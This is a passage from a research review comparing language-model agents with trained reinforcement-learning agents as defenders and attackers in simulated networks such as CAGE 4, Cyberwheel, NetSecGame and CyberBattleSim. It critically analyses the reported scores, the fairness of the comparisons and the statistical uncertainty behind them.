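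The choice of model was based on results from the mixed team, in which a language model controlled the defender of the three headquarters zones and four KEEP agents guarded one zone each. Against the standard attacker, o3-mini lost the fewest points but took the longest. The second best, o1-mini, took about as long. GPT-4o-mini was the fastest and ranked third. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest score, though it ran faster than o3-mini and o1-mini.

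That ranking is weak evidence of the models' skill, because all five defenders share one score and four of them were the same trained policy in every run. Castro and colleagues still chose GPT-4o-mini for the remaining experiments as the best balance of speed and score. The main comparison therefore compares KEEP with a small, cheap model that wasn't the best one they tried.

### The scores

Castro and colleagues compared four teams: one that sleeps on every step, one of five language models, one of five KEEP agents, and the mixed team. They retrained KEEP with the message code as part of its input. Each condition ran for two episodes of 500 steps. The teams faced the standard attacker and four variants that Singh and colleagues wrote. One scans quickly and noisily, one scans slowly to avoid alerts, one concentrates on Impact, and one degrades the services that users rely on.

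| | Five GPT-4o-mini agents | Five retrained KEEP agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return over the attackers | −2547.2 | −493 |
| Standard deviation | 498.8 | 95.9 |
| Average running time | 4,704.6 s | 45.2 s |

The gap of 2,054 points is more than four times the larger standard deviation, so two episodes per condition are enough to show which team did better, but not by how much. KEEP's score is also far from the −193.68 it scored in the competition, which is unsurprising for a retrained version that faced four unfamiliar attackers. Rice and colleagues describe the comparison as internal to one test set-up, so neither team's score should be compared with the leaderboard.

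KEEP's score changed little across attackers. The language model team did slightly better against the slow scanner than against the others, but against the Impact attacker it scored worse than the team that did nothing for the whole episode.

### What the speed gap costs

The KEEP team ran about 104 times as fast as the language model team. Castro and colleagues measured a larger ratio, about 150, for choosing a single action. The ratio for a whole run is probably smaller because it includes time both teams spend waiting for the simulator. Neither ratio includes the time spent training KEEP or writing prompts.

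If a running time covers the two episodes of one condition, the language model team needed about 4.7 seconds for each step, or a little under a second per defender. Rice and colleagues note that an intrusion moves across hosts in minutes, so this might be fast enough on a real network. A real response such as rebuilding a server from a clean image also takes far longer than deciding to do it.

The delay does more damage to the research. At this speed, the 100 episodes needed for an official CAGE 4 score would take GPT-4o-mini about 65 hours, while KEEP would finish in under 40 minutes. Running 100 episodes against each of the five attackers would take the language model team almost two weeks, and the stronger o3-mini was slower still. The slowness of language models therefore affected which model was used and how precisely its performance could be measured.

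### Decoys and analysis against recovery

Castro and colleagues compared the behaviour of the two kinds of defender by counting the actions of an o3-mini agent in the mixed team and a KEEP agent over one episode each, both against the standard attacker.

The language model spent most of its steps planting decoys and analysing hosts, and it avoided Restore. It used Remove or blocked traffic between zones when another defender's message reported a possible compromise. If the report concerned only user-level access elsewhere in the network, it preferred a decoy or another Analyse to a block. KEEP mostly used Monitor, Sleep and Remove, and rarely used Restore or blocked traffic. Castro and colleagues describe its strategy as passive.

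That description is probably mistaken. Rice and colleagues point out that KEEP has no Sleep action, so the Sleeps in its record are most likely steps when it was still busy, often cleaning a host. In the audit, the released KEEP team carried out about 103 Removes and 77 Restores per episode, or more than one recovery every three steps.

The language model's record is easier to interpret because it wrote a reason for every action. Castro and colleagues turned 499 pairs of action and reason into numerical vectors with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. They then grouped the vectors with a standard clustering method, which gave four groups:

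- 202 pairs in which the agent saw nothing suspicious and analysed a host or planted a decoy as a precaution;
- 103 in which it reacted to repeated low-level connection notices, or to warnings from other defenders;
- 93 in which a decoy or an Analyse had failed and it ran Analyse to find out why;
- 101 in which a decoy was still being set up and it ran Analyse to check on it.

In the last two groups, which make up 39% of the episode, the agent was responding to what had happened to its previous command. Rice and colleagues single out the group of 101 as a published case of the silent drop.

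Decoys can be useful, as the strong CAGE 2 entries that relied on them show, but their value on CAGE 4 is less clear. Rice and colleagues tested two hand-written defenders, both helped by the same supervisory rule, against their impact-focused attacker. The defender that planted decoys finished 40.7 points behind the version without them, although it won 41 of the 100 episodes. That difference is too small to explain a gap of two thousand points. The model's avoidance of Restore is a more likely cause, because an intruder with root access stays on a host until someone restores it. Castro and colleagues suspect that their own prompt led to this avoidance. It described how Restore and traffic blocks disrupt users, and the model may have taken that as a reason not to use them.

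### Does the test favour reinforcement learning?

Castro and colleagues argue that the environment gives the trained policy an unfair advantage. They name several causes, and some could explain much more of the gap than others.

The prompt didn't define Sleep. The researchers left it out to keep the agent active, and they suggest that including it could improve the score when actions are in progress. The audit gives a reason to expect little improvement. H-MARL Expert's extra loss without its busy check came entirely from the penalty for discarded Restores, so a language model that hardly ever uses Restore would lose almost no points to penalties on discarded commands. It could still lose points if it didn't realise that a command had been discarded. The "in progress" status refers to the earlier action, so a model that orders an Analyse while a decoy is being set up might conclude that the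 Analyse is running. Defining Sleep would reduce that confusion and save some calls to the model, but it is unlikely to recover a large part of the 2,054 points.

The hidden reward is a stronger point, because KEEP trained on the same quantity used to compare the teams, while the language model wasn't told about it. Castro and colleagues withheld the reward deliberately to see how a model reasons in a realistic incident. They expect that describing the reward, the length of each action and the attackers' strategies would raise the score but make the behaviour less realistic. Part of this concern seems overstated. A human analyst who joins a company learns which services matter most and how long a rebuild keeps a machine offline, so a prompt could include those facts without making the incident unrealistic. The experiment tests the model's general security judgement on a task whose priorities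 it wasn't given.

Another objection is that the CAGE 4 reward deducts points mostly when users can't work, whereas real intruders often take control of systems without disturbing anyone. Castro and colleagues use this to explain the result against the Impact attacker, which gains high privileges and then disrupts only a few hosts. They think the sleeping team's better score didn't reflect how secure the network was. Under this reward, a defender can score worse than no defender because its own actions, such as blocking a zone, also stop users from working.

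The objection is partly right, because CAGE 4's reward, unlike CAGE 2's, has no term for hosts that Red merely holds. It does penalise Impact and visits to compromised services. More importantly, Castro and colleagues don't report how many hosts the attacker held under each team, so there is no evidence that the language models kept the network more secure than their score suggests. A team that avoids Restore probably left many intruders in place. The result against the Impact attacker also rests on two episodes, so it gives only weak support to any explanation.

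The experiment therefore underestimates what language models could do on CAGE 4 with a better model, a better prompt and a record of past events, though these changes might not close the gap with trained policies.

### What the written reasons explain

The second premise for using language models was that they can explain their choices, and this was their clearest advantage in the study. The agent's stated reasons made it possible to diagnose its behaviour, since its 101 attempts to check on an unfinished decoy would otherwise have looked like an unexplained preference for the Analyse action.

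When the model mistook a message from defender 3 for one from defender 4, an operator relying on the model's explanation would have looked for an intruder in the wrong zone. The model also misread levels of compromise and security events. Nothing in the written explanation reveals these mistakes, so the operator can only catch them by decoding the original byte. The explanations help an operator who has time to check them against the observation, but may otherwise mislead.

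No one tested whether the model's stated reasons cause its actions, for example by deleting the warning it cites and checking whether it still orders the Remove. Castro and colleagues instead looked at whether the reasons fall into sensible themes, and concluded that the agent reasons from a security standpoint. The four clusters they found are consistent with that, but they show only what the model wrote about in one episode, and the method would also group wrong reasons together if they were well phrased. The sample covers a single agent, and no security operators judged whether the explanations were useful.

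The comparison's analysis of KEEP gives some support to the complaint about RL. KEEP does not output reasons for its actions, so the researchers had to infer its strategy from action counts, and they appear to have mistaken a busy agent for a passive one.

### Moving the comparison to CAGE 2

Two of the objections to the CAGE 4 experiment do not apply to CAGE 2, which has no busy periods for an agent to misunderstand and whose reward directly counts the hosts that Red controls. Mohammadi, Davis and Kiely (2025) used simulations of CAGE 2 in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Kiely is also the lead author of the organisers' reports on CAGE 2 and CAGE 4.

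The French telecommunications company Orange has released a larger set of experiments. Its *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware* describes tests of several language models and prompting strategies against a PPO baseline, with different attackers and network layouts. The tests run in CybORG++, the repaired version of CAGE 2 by Emerson and colleagues. According to its full title, the paper evaluates prompting and memory, both of which Castro and colleagues had kept fixed in their main comparison.

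It is also harder for a language model to beat the best trained policies on CAGE 2, because they have little left to improve. The different layouts could help the language model, since PPO policies with the usual vector input are known to handle them poorly.

Orange published the prompts, the configuration files, the logs of every reported experiment and the code for the statistical analysis. Others can therefore draw on much more than one episode to explain and judge how these agents behave.

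### A comparison that the language models won

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) compared trained and untrained defenders in Cyberwheel on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. The defender has two levels. Every five steps, a planner chooses the subnet to defend, and at every step an executor plants a decoy there, isolates a host from the network, or does nothing. Either level can be a PPO policy or a language model with no task training.

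The attacker is a script that starts on a random host, scans the network, gathers information, moves to other hosts, raises its privileges and finally disrupts a server. Doppalapudi and colleagues report two main measures. The compromise rate is the percentage of steps on which the attacker moves to a new host, and the impact rate is the percentage on which it disrupts its target. Lower rates are better for the defender. Each configuration played 20 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the compromise rate followed by the impact rate, in per cent, for some of the defenders.

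| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and PPO | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and PPO | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B at both levels | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B at both levels | 2.10 / 0.60 | 2.25 / 0.25 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| Trendyol-70B at both levels | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
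| Llama-3.2-3B at both levels | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

On the largest network, the attacker reached about 18 new hosts per episode against the PPO team and one against Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters. Trendyol-70B, a model of the same size specialised for cybersecurity, did little better than PPO there, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did worse than PPO on the two smaller networks.

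Most of the gain came from the executor. With a PPO executor, a language model planner lowered the rates on the large network only moderately, and on the small network Llama-3.3-70B raised the impact rate from 1.22% to 16.45%. One possible reason is that the PPO executor had trained alongside a PPO planner and didn't adapt well to another planner's choices. On the large network, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B all scored 11.75 and 9.25 as planners, which suggests that either they chose the same subnets or their choices had little effect on the executor. Doppalapudi and colleagues didn't test a PPO planner with a language model executor, which would separate the contributions of the two levels.

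The language models probably did so much better here than on CAGE 4 partly because of what they could observe. Cyberwheel's defender sees, for each host, a fading history of past alerts, its own earlier isolations and decoys, and an estimate of how far the attack has progressed. On CAGE 4 the model had only the current step and its last action. State tracking has a large effect on language model agents in CAGE 2 as well. The Cyberwheel models also had far fewer ways to go wrong, because they chose among three kinds of action and every reply parsed into a valid one. The o3-mini agent's preference for decoys, which helped it little on CAGE 4, suits an environment where decoys are one of only two active measures and carry no immediate penalty.

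The size of the win is harder to trust than its direction because the two rates omit the harm that the defender does. The PPO agents trained on a reward that deducts 1 point for each isolation, plus 10 if the host was clean, but the results include neither this reward nor the number of isolated hosts. A defender that cut off half the network would also stop the attacker from spreading, and it would score very well on both rates. This is the reverse of Castro and colleagues' complaint about CAGE 4, since the two rates here measure compromise and leave out availability.

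It's also unclear how strong the PPO baseline was. Doppalapudi and colleagues trained a separate PPO team for each network, yet the teams did much worse on larger networks. They don't report how long they trained the teams, and they say they didn't try to match the two approaches on data or computing power. All runs used one random seed, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. On CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues found large differences between training runs of the same method. The comparison also has no idle defender, so we can't tell how much the PPO teams learned. The evidence supports the claim that a capable language model with a good summary of the past can outplay these PPO teams, but it doesn't establish that the model can outplay a strong one.

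Each model returned its choice as a structured reply, and the two Qwen models also reasoned at length before choosing a subnet. Doppalapudi and colleagues leave the analysis of these decision traces to future work, so the experiment provides no evidence about the models' explanations. The traces could also show whether the three planners with identical scores picked the same subnets.

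## Language models as attackers in simulated networks

The claim that a language model can match a trained RL agent without task-specific training was first made about attackers. Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues reported in *Out of the Cage* (2024, preprint 2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4, with no practice in the environment, did as well as trained attackers or better in most of their tests. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. The design of the comparison still matters, because later studies share some of its weaknesses.

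### GPT-4 against Q-learning in NetSecGame

Rigaki and colleagues built NetSecGame for this study and ran two versions of it. The small version has five servers in one subnet and one client machine in another, and the full version has five clients. The attacker starts on a client and needs at least five actions to find the target data and send it to the outside server. It loses 1 point for each action, gains 100 for winning, and loses 50 if it is detected, which ends the episode.

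The researchers tried several prompt designs. The simplest is a single prompt containing the rules, the latest actions, the current state, one example of each action type and a request for the next action. Their ReAct design makes two calls to the model per step. In the first call, the model lists the objects it knows about and what it could do with each. In the second, it reads that list along with the rules, the state, the examples and its recent actions, and names one action in a fixed format. The memory labels each past action as valid or invalid, and as useful if it changed the state. These labels partly replace the reward, because the environment gives no points for intermediate progress.

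Agent design mattered a lot for the weaker model. In the small network without a defender, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 33% of its episodes with ReAct but none with the single prompt, mainly because it repeated itself. GPT-4 won every completed episode with either design, although usage limits on OpenAI's service cut off two of its 30 single-prompt runs. A third design made the model's output more random whenever the model repeated itself. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate to 27% but lowered GPT-4's to 43%.

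Rigaki and colleagues then compared GPT-4 using ReAct with two random attackers, one of which never repeats an action, and a Q-learning agent trained for 50,000 episodes. GPT-4 played 30 episodes per condition. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a limit of 60 steps.

| Attacker | Small, no defender | Small, defender | Full, no defender | Full, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.21 | 2.99 | 19.43 | 2.18 |
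| Random, no repeats | 54.76 | 16.28 | 41.32 | 9.63 |
| Q-learning | 67.41 | 77.96 | 58.74 | 71.00 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 100.00 | 83.33 | 100.00 | 50.00 |

Without a defender, GPT-4 was clearly better. It also needed about as many moves as human experts. Eight experts averaged 17.68 moves over 22 sessions of the small version, and GPT-4's average return of 83.10 works out to about 16.9 moves, because a win is worth 100 points minus the number of moves. Rigaki and colleagues call this test informal. The human players noticed patterns, such as which subnet mattered, whereas GPT-4 kept no memory from one episode to the next.

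The defender is a fixed rule that detects repeated actions and long runs of scanning with some probability. Q-learning did better with the defender present than without it, probably because the detections trained it not to repeat actions. GPT-4's prompt did not tell it to avoid a defender, and it sometimes scanned one host after another, which the rule is designed to detect. In the full network, the defender detected GPT-4 in 43% of episodes and Q-learning in 25%.

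With only 30 episodes, GPT-4's 50% win rate in the larger network has a 95% interval of about 31% to 69%, which barely excludes Q-learning's 71%. In the small network, GPT-4's interval runs from about 65% to 94%, which includes Q-learning's 78%. So there is no good evidence that GPT-4 was the better attacker when a defender was monitoring the network, and weak evidence that it was worse in the larger network.

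### How strong was the trained baseline?

The abstract of *Out of the Cage* describes the trained opponents as state-of-the-art, which is generous for NetSecGame. The Q-learning agent there kept its values in a table, a method from 1992, and a table can't carry over what it learns in one state to a similar one. Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, estimate the number of states in a version of the scenario with 11 hosts. If each host is unknown, known or controlled, and each of the 42 other facts about the network is either known or not, there are

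3¹¹ × 2⁴² ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁷ states.

Many of these can never occur in play, but the contrast is still large. In 50,000 training episodes of 100 steps each, the agent takes at most 5 million steps.

The reported returns for Q-learning also don't fit the rules of the game. In the full network without a defender, it won 58.74% of its episodes. If it won every one of those in the minimum five moves and used up all 60 steps in the others, its average return would be

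0.5874 × 95 − 0.4126 × 60 ≈ 31,

but the reported return is 48.0. Either the figure contains an error or the Q-learning runs followed a different step limit. If the limit was shorter, the win rate understates what the agent could have done in 60 steps, and GPT-4's lead is too large.

Some of the conditions favoured the trained agent. The network addresses changed in every episode for GPT-4, but they had to stay fixed for Q-learning because its table would otherwise have been useless. The Q-learning agent could therefore memorise the network's layout over 50,000 episodes, while GPT-4 started each episode without having seen it. Lukáš and colleagues later designed their experiment around performance on changed addresses.

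### A second environment, with a better baseline

Rigaki and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with a deep Q-learning agent on CyberBattleSim's chain network, in which the attacker has to take over ten machines one after another to reach the last host. Each agent won all ten of its evaluation episodes. The Q-learning agent needed 22.3 steps on average, close to the minimum of 22, and GPT-4 needed 31.0.

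GPT-4 nonetheless had a slightly higher return, 6,160.7 against 6,154.2. In this environment, an attacker can earn extra points with actions it doesn't need to win. GPT-4 did better on return but worse on speed.

The trained agent reached this level after at most 5,000 training steps (50 episodes of up to 100 steps each), so RL doesn't always need long training. The researchers also fitted the language model's prompt to the task by hand. In early trials on the network they later used for the test, the model stopped searching when it had found every machine except the last, so they added a false statement to the prompt that the network had more than 20 computers.

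### What followed: a smaller model with task training

The same group next asked whether a model small enough to run on one graphics card could replace GPT-4. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) fine-tuned Zephyr-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and named the result Hackphyr. They used supervised training, without rewards, on about 1,640 questions and answers. Most teach the model to understand the game's state and rules, 450 teach it to write valid actions, and 113 come from useful moves GPT-4 had made in the small network.

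They added a third scenario with two server subnets, in which the attacker must first take over a server in one subnet to reach the other. Solving this scenario takes at least eight steps. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a limit of 100 steps, first without and then with the defender.

| Attacker | Small | Full | Three subnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.99 / 3.76 | 31.16 / 2.72 | 4.86 / 0.13 |
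| Q-learning | 67.41 / 77.96 | 58.74 / 71.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Zephyr-7b, no task training | 30.46 / 3.00 | 23.65 / 3.33 | 1.75 / 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.00 / 20.00 | 30.00 / 16.67 | 10.00 / 6.67 |
| Hackphyr | 94.00 / 59.77 | 89.10 / 44.00 | 50.34 / 23.33 |
| GPT-4 | 100.00 / 83.33 | 100.00 / 53.33 | 82.35 / 36.36 |

Without task training, Zephyr-7b did worse than random play in every scenario without a defender, so having read about security doesn't guarantee that a language model will attack well. GPT-4 attacked well without such training, but a small model needed about 1,640 training examples to come close. The best evidence for Hackphyr comes from the full and three-subnet networks, which were not part of its fine-tuning.

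Q-learning never won in the three-subnet scenario, even though the addresses and the target stayed fixed. After 50,000 training episodes it still did worse than random play, so it had learned nothing useful. Rigaki and colleagues kept the learning rate and number of episodes they had used in the easier networks, so this result is evidence against tabular Q-learning with those settings, but only weak evidence about RL attackers in general. The Q-learning figures for the other two scenarios are identical to those in *Out of the Cage*, where the limit was 60 steps, which adds to the doubt about which limit they used.

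### DefenderBench and its missing trained agent

Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025) tested many more models on CyberBattleSim in *DefenderBench*, a toolkit from Microsoft and the University of British Columbia with both attack and defence tasks. The model is the attacker in the two network tasks, the chain and the less regular ToyCTF. It reads the known part of the network as structured text, together with the full history of its actions and their results. Each episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each score is an average over five runs.

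Zhang and colleagues use "winning rate" to mean the percentage of machines that the attacker took over. The table shows some of the results.

| Attacker | Chain | ToyCTF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 100.00 | 76.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.00 | 56.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.00 | 33.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.00 | 46.67 |
| o3 | 83.30 | 20.00 |
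| GPT-4.1 | 66.67 | 66.70 |
| GPT-4o | 62.50 | 50.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.22 | 19.44 |
| Random actions | 19.44 | 22.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.67 | 16.67 |

The lowest scores overstate what the models achieved, because the machine they start on counts towards the score. The weakest models on the chain scored 8.33%, or one machine out of twelve, and generally took over nothing beyond that starting machine. On ToyCTF the weakest scores cluster at about 16.7%, probably for the same reason. OpenAI's o3, a model built for long reasoning, did slightly worse on ToyCTF than random actions.

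GPT-4o-mini, which Castro and colleagues used for their team of defenders, also performed close to random play as an attacker on both networks. Attack and defence are different tasks, but this result supports the suspicion that their team was weak for a team of language model defenders.

Asking the models to think step by step before each action raised GPT-4o's average over the two networks from 56.3% to 73.3% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 61.1% to 44.5%. With only five runs per network, part of these changes may be due to chance.

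All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones on these two tasks. Newer results might not be informative anyway, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already took over every machine on both networks and stronger models could improve only by taking fewer steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 75 steps on ToyCTF and 50.2 on the chain, where Llama 3.3 70B needed 26.5.

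DefenderBench compares language models only with a baseline that takes random actions, so it can't show whether they attack better than trained RL agents. Results from other papers don't fill this gap well. Rigaki and colleagues' trained agent solved its chain network in 22.3 steps, fewer than any of the step counts above, but they describe that network as having ten machines, while Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as having twelve. For ToyCTF, the published RL results are total rewards over episodes of 1,500 steps or more, which can't be converted into a share of machines taken within 100 steps.

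The models may also have benefited from reading descriptions of the two networks, or even solutions, in pretraining, since both networks are part of CyberBattleSim's public code. Zhang and colleagues don't test for this. Randomizing the addresses and targets, as NetSecGame does, would reduce the problem.

### Scripts that a language model wrote beforehand

*Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark that includes a trained baseline. It uses six networks for the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), a program for training automated attackers. One network came with the simulator and a language model generated the other five. The researchers gave an unnamed language model each network's configuration file and asked it for a Python program that would look for ways to compromise that network. Some programs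 probe every host in turn, some follow the stages of an intrusion from machine to machine, and others go straight for the most sensitive hosts.

The RL baseline used Double Q-learning, which keeps two estimates of each action's value so that it doesn't overrate actions that happened to go well. Each script played 1,000 episodes on each network. The table gives the scripts' success rates in per cent and the trained agent's single outcome.

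| Network | Double Q-learning | Probing script | Stage-by-stage script | Targeted script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASim's own | 1 success in 1 run | 95.2 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Generated 1 | 0 in 1 | 61.9 | 100.0 | 65.2 |
| Generated 2 | 0 in 1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 58.2 |
| Generated 3 | 1 in 1 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 87.3 |
| Generated 4 | 0 in 1 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Generated 5 | 0 in 1 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
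| All six | 2 in 6 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 80.9 |

Kampakis and colleagues report the outcomes of Double Q-learning as 100.0% and 0.0%, but each percentage comes from one run. At 95% confidence, one success in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, and one failure with a rate as high as 97.5%. The results for individual networks therefore provide almost no information about the trained agent. It succeeded in two of six runs, which suggests that it often failed, but six runs are too few to measure how often.

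The 6,000 episodes behind each script's total also make the result look more precise than it is. They measure how often one fixed program succeeds under different chance events in the simulation. A claim about language models depends instead on how much the result would change if the model wrote the program again, which the episodes don't measure. A language model also generated five of the networks, and it may have built them in ways that suit model-written scripts.

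The scripts had much more information than the trained agent. The configuration file lists the subnets, the hosts with their services, the firewall rules, the available exploits with their chances of success, and the sensitive targets. The trained agent had to discover what worked by trial and error. The stage-by-stage script, which scored best, also starts from machines the attacker already holds, and Kampakis and colleagues don't describe such a start for the other attackers.

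It is unclear whether the scripts and the trained agent were tested in the same environment. The prompt asked for code that would emulate the network and print whether it had been compromised, while Kampakis and colleagues describe only the Double Q-learning agent as connected directly to NASim. If each script's result came from its own emulation, a mistake in that emulation could count as a success.

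Kampakis and colleagues also report that the scripts were 25,000 to 50,000 times as fast as the trained agent. They calculated this by dividing the agent's training time, between 15 and 29 minutes per network, by the time a finished script takes to run. A fair comparison would be between the time the language model took to write the script and the agent's training time, or between the script's running time and the time a trained agent takes to play one episode.

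In a program of this kind, the language model isn't involved once the episode starts, and ordinary code handles any adaptation during the attack. The program is therefore not a language model agent in the same sense as those in the other studies. It most resembles B-line, the scripted attacker in CAGE 2 that also knows the network in advance. The benchmark provides some evidence that a language model can write a working attack planner from a complete description of a network. To find out how good that planner is, the researchers would have to compare it with a conventional planning program or a human expert's script given the same file.

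### What makes an attacker comparison fair

The number of training episodes an RL agent needs depends on the method and the task. 50,000 episodes were too few for a tabular agent in the three-subnet network, while 50 were plenty for a neural network on the chain. For a fair comparison, researchers would train the RL agent until its score stops improving, repeat the training with several random seeds, and tune the agent about as carefully as the prompt. Rigaki and colleagues compared three prompt designs with two models before choosing one, but kept the settings of their Q-learning agent the same across networks. None of the three comparisons with a trained agent reports several independent training runs of a modern method in the harder networks, and none includes a trained attacker with a planner and an executor.

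Pretraining a language model takes far more computing power than any of these RL agents used, but it happens once and serves every task. When comparing the computing power needed to attack one more network, it therefore makes sense to leave out pretraining but include what each reply and any fine-tuning, such as Hackphyr's, require.

**Action masks.** Each of the attacker's five types of action in NetSecGame needs details such as a source, a target or a data item. Lukáš and colleagues count the combinations for N = 11 hosts, M = 4 networks, S = 13 services and D = 5 data items:

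NM + 2N² + NS + N²D = 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1,034 actions.

They assume that between 10 and 100 of these are valid at any moment. An agent choosing at random from the whole list would therefore waste 90% to 99% of its steps.

Most of the RL attackers do not have to work out which actions are valid. In the experiments of Lukáš and colleagues, the deep Q-learning agent's code lists the valid actions and removes redundant ones, such as scans it has already done, and the neural network scores only the rest. Another trained agent gets a mask of valid actions from the environment. Even the random attacker picks only from valid actions. The language model gets the rules, some examples of valid actions and its last ten actions with their results, and has to put together a valid action itself.

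A mask is useful knowledge supplied by a programmer, much like the rules in a prompt, so it isn't unfair in itself. But if only one side has a mask, part of the difference in scores reflects the ability to write valid commands. Researchers could give the language model the same list of valid actions, or run it with and without the list to see how much of the gap disappears. In the small NetSecGame network, random play without repeats reached 55%, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with ReAct, which suggests that valid and varied moves alone improve results considerably.

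A language model is supposed to bring general security knowledge, so removing that knowledge would defeat the purpose of the test. Facts about the particular network, however, can give the model an unfair advantage. The configuration file in the August 2026 benchmark is an obvious example, and a description of a well-known public network in the pretraining data could have a similar effect. An RL agent that trains and plays on the same network also has this advantage, because its weights or table contain the layout. A comparison can be fair if both agents know the network or if neither does, and researchers should say which case they are testing.

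In *Out of the Cage*, the target data changes in every episode, but the agent's listed state doesn't include the target. A Q-learning agent using only that state can't identify which data to steal, and can only learn a route that works for several possible targets. If the language model's instructions named the target, it had decisive information that the Q-learning agent lacked. The Q-learning agent, however, knew more about the defender, because it had encountered it in training, while GPT-4's prompt included no advice on avoiding it.

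Researchers need to judge language model and reinforcement learning agents by the same success criterion. An attacker that takes over eleven of the twelve machines on the chain scores 91.7% in DefenderBench. The same attacker scores 0% if the criterion is reaching the last machine, as in the test by Rigaki and colleagues. Their own agent did something close to this before they changed its prompt. Kunz and colleagues use a third criterion, describing the attacker's goal in CyberBattleSim as owning a portion of the network. Researchers also need to give both agents the same step limit, since a random attacker that doesn't repeat itself wins in NetSecGame if it has enough steps. The simulator should determine whether an attack succeeded, because an attack program may be wrong about its own success.

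## What happens when the network changes or grows

Real networks rarely stay as they were when an agent trained on them, because administrators renumber subnets, add and retire machines, and change firewall rules. An agent transfers well if it still performs well after a change it did not encounter in training. Researchers usually report the drop in score from familiar networks to the changed one, and they call the test zero-shot if the agent gets no further training before it. The third premise for using language models is that RL transfers poorly, meaning that this drop is large for RL agents.

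How much an agent's performance drops depends on what changes. If only the addresses change, a good plan still works as long as the agent can recognise the machines under their new addresses. A new layout changes which hosts connect or what software they run, so the plan itself may have to change. If the number of hosts changes, a policy with a fixed list of inputs can't run on the new network at all. A new opponent behaves differently on the same network. Some researchers instead train a separate policy for each network size, which tests whether a training method copes with large networks, not whether a trained agent still works when its network grows.

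### The same network under new addresses

Lukáš and colleagues made six versions of the network that differ only in their IP addresses, trained the agents on five and tested them on the sixth. The task was NetSecGame's usual data theft, with 100 steps per episode and no defender.

Three agents learn in the conventional way. Two use deep Q-learning (DQN) and describe each available action by 12 numbers, such as how many services run on the source machine and how far the attack on the target has progressed. One of them also keeps a separate store of successful steps to learn from. The third uses double deep Q-learning (DDQN). A pretrained text-embedding model turns its whole observation, including addresses, into a vector, and a neural network scores every action from that vector.

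Two agents use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The ReAct agent has the two-call design that Rigaki and colleagues gave GPT-4, and no task training. In the other agent, LLM-BERT, gpt-oss-120b only writes an analysis of the situation. Small text models, trained on 13,109 actions that the ReAct agent took on the five training versions, then choose the type of action and fill in its details.

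The last three agents have a mechanism meant for unfamiliar networks. The conceptual agent puts a translator in front of an ordinary Q-table. Hand-written rules rename each machine by its role, for example "a controlled host with port 22 open", and convert the chosen action back into real addresses. MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which look for starting weights that a little practice can quickly adapt. MAML starts from weights θ, practises on training network i, and obtains adapted weights

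θᵢ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on network i).

MAML takes three such steps, then changes θ so that the adapted weights do better on fresh episodes from the same network. Reptile instead moves θ part of the way towards the adapted weights. Only these two agents could learn on the sixth version of the network. MAML played 150 practice episodes there before its 350 scored ones.

| Agent | Wins on the sixth version (%) | Mean steps per episode | Source of valid actions |
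|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.0 | 98.5 | its own list |
| DQN, one store | 2.1 | 99.0 | its own list |
| DQN, two stores | 3.1 | 97.8 | its own list |
| DDQN on embedded text | 0.0 | 100.0 | mask from the environment |
| ReAct | 95.1 | 31.2 | unclear |
| LLM-BERT | 51.6 | 57.7 | unclear |
| Reptile | 2.8 | 98.9 | its own list |
| MAML | 40.0 | 84.8 | its own list |
| Conceptual Q-learning | 65.5 | 67.2 | its own list, cut down by rules |

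All the RL agents therefore chose from valid actions only. Lukáš and colleagues describe the two language model agents as restricted in the same way, but 12 of the ReAct agent's 13 losses came from using up its allowance of invalid actions. Those losses would have been impossible if the restriction had been complete, so the ReAct agent probably won with less help than the trained agents had.

It won 250 of 263 episodes, and its 30-point lead over the conceptual agent is far too large to be due to chance. The ±22-point spread around its win rate, which Lukáš and colleagues read as a sign of instability, is just the standard deviation of a single win or loss at this rate, √(0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.22.

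The ReAct agent's win is little evidence of transfer, because the agent never trained on any of the six versions and the sixth was no less familiar to it than the other five. Its score measures how well gpt-oss-120b plays this scenario, and GPT-4 had already won every episode of a similar one with no defender present. The experiment does show that a model that hasn't been trained on the scenario can be the better choice when addresses change.

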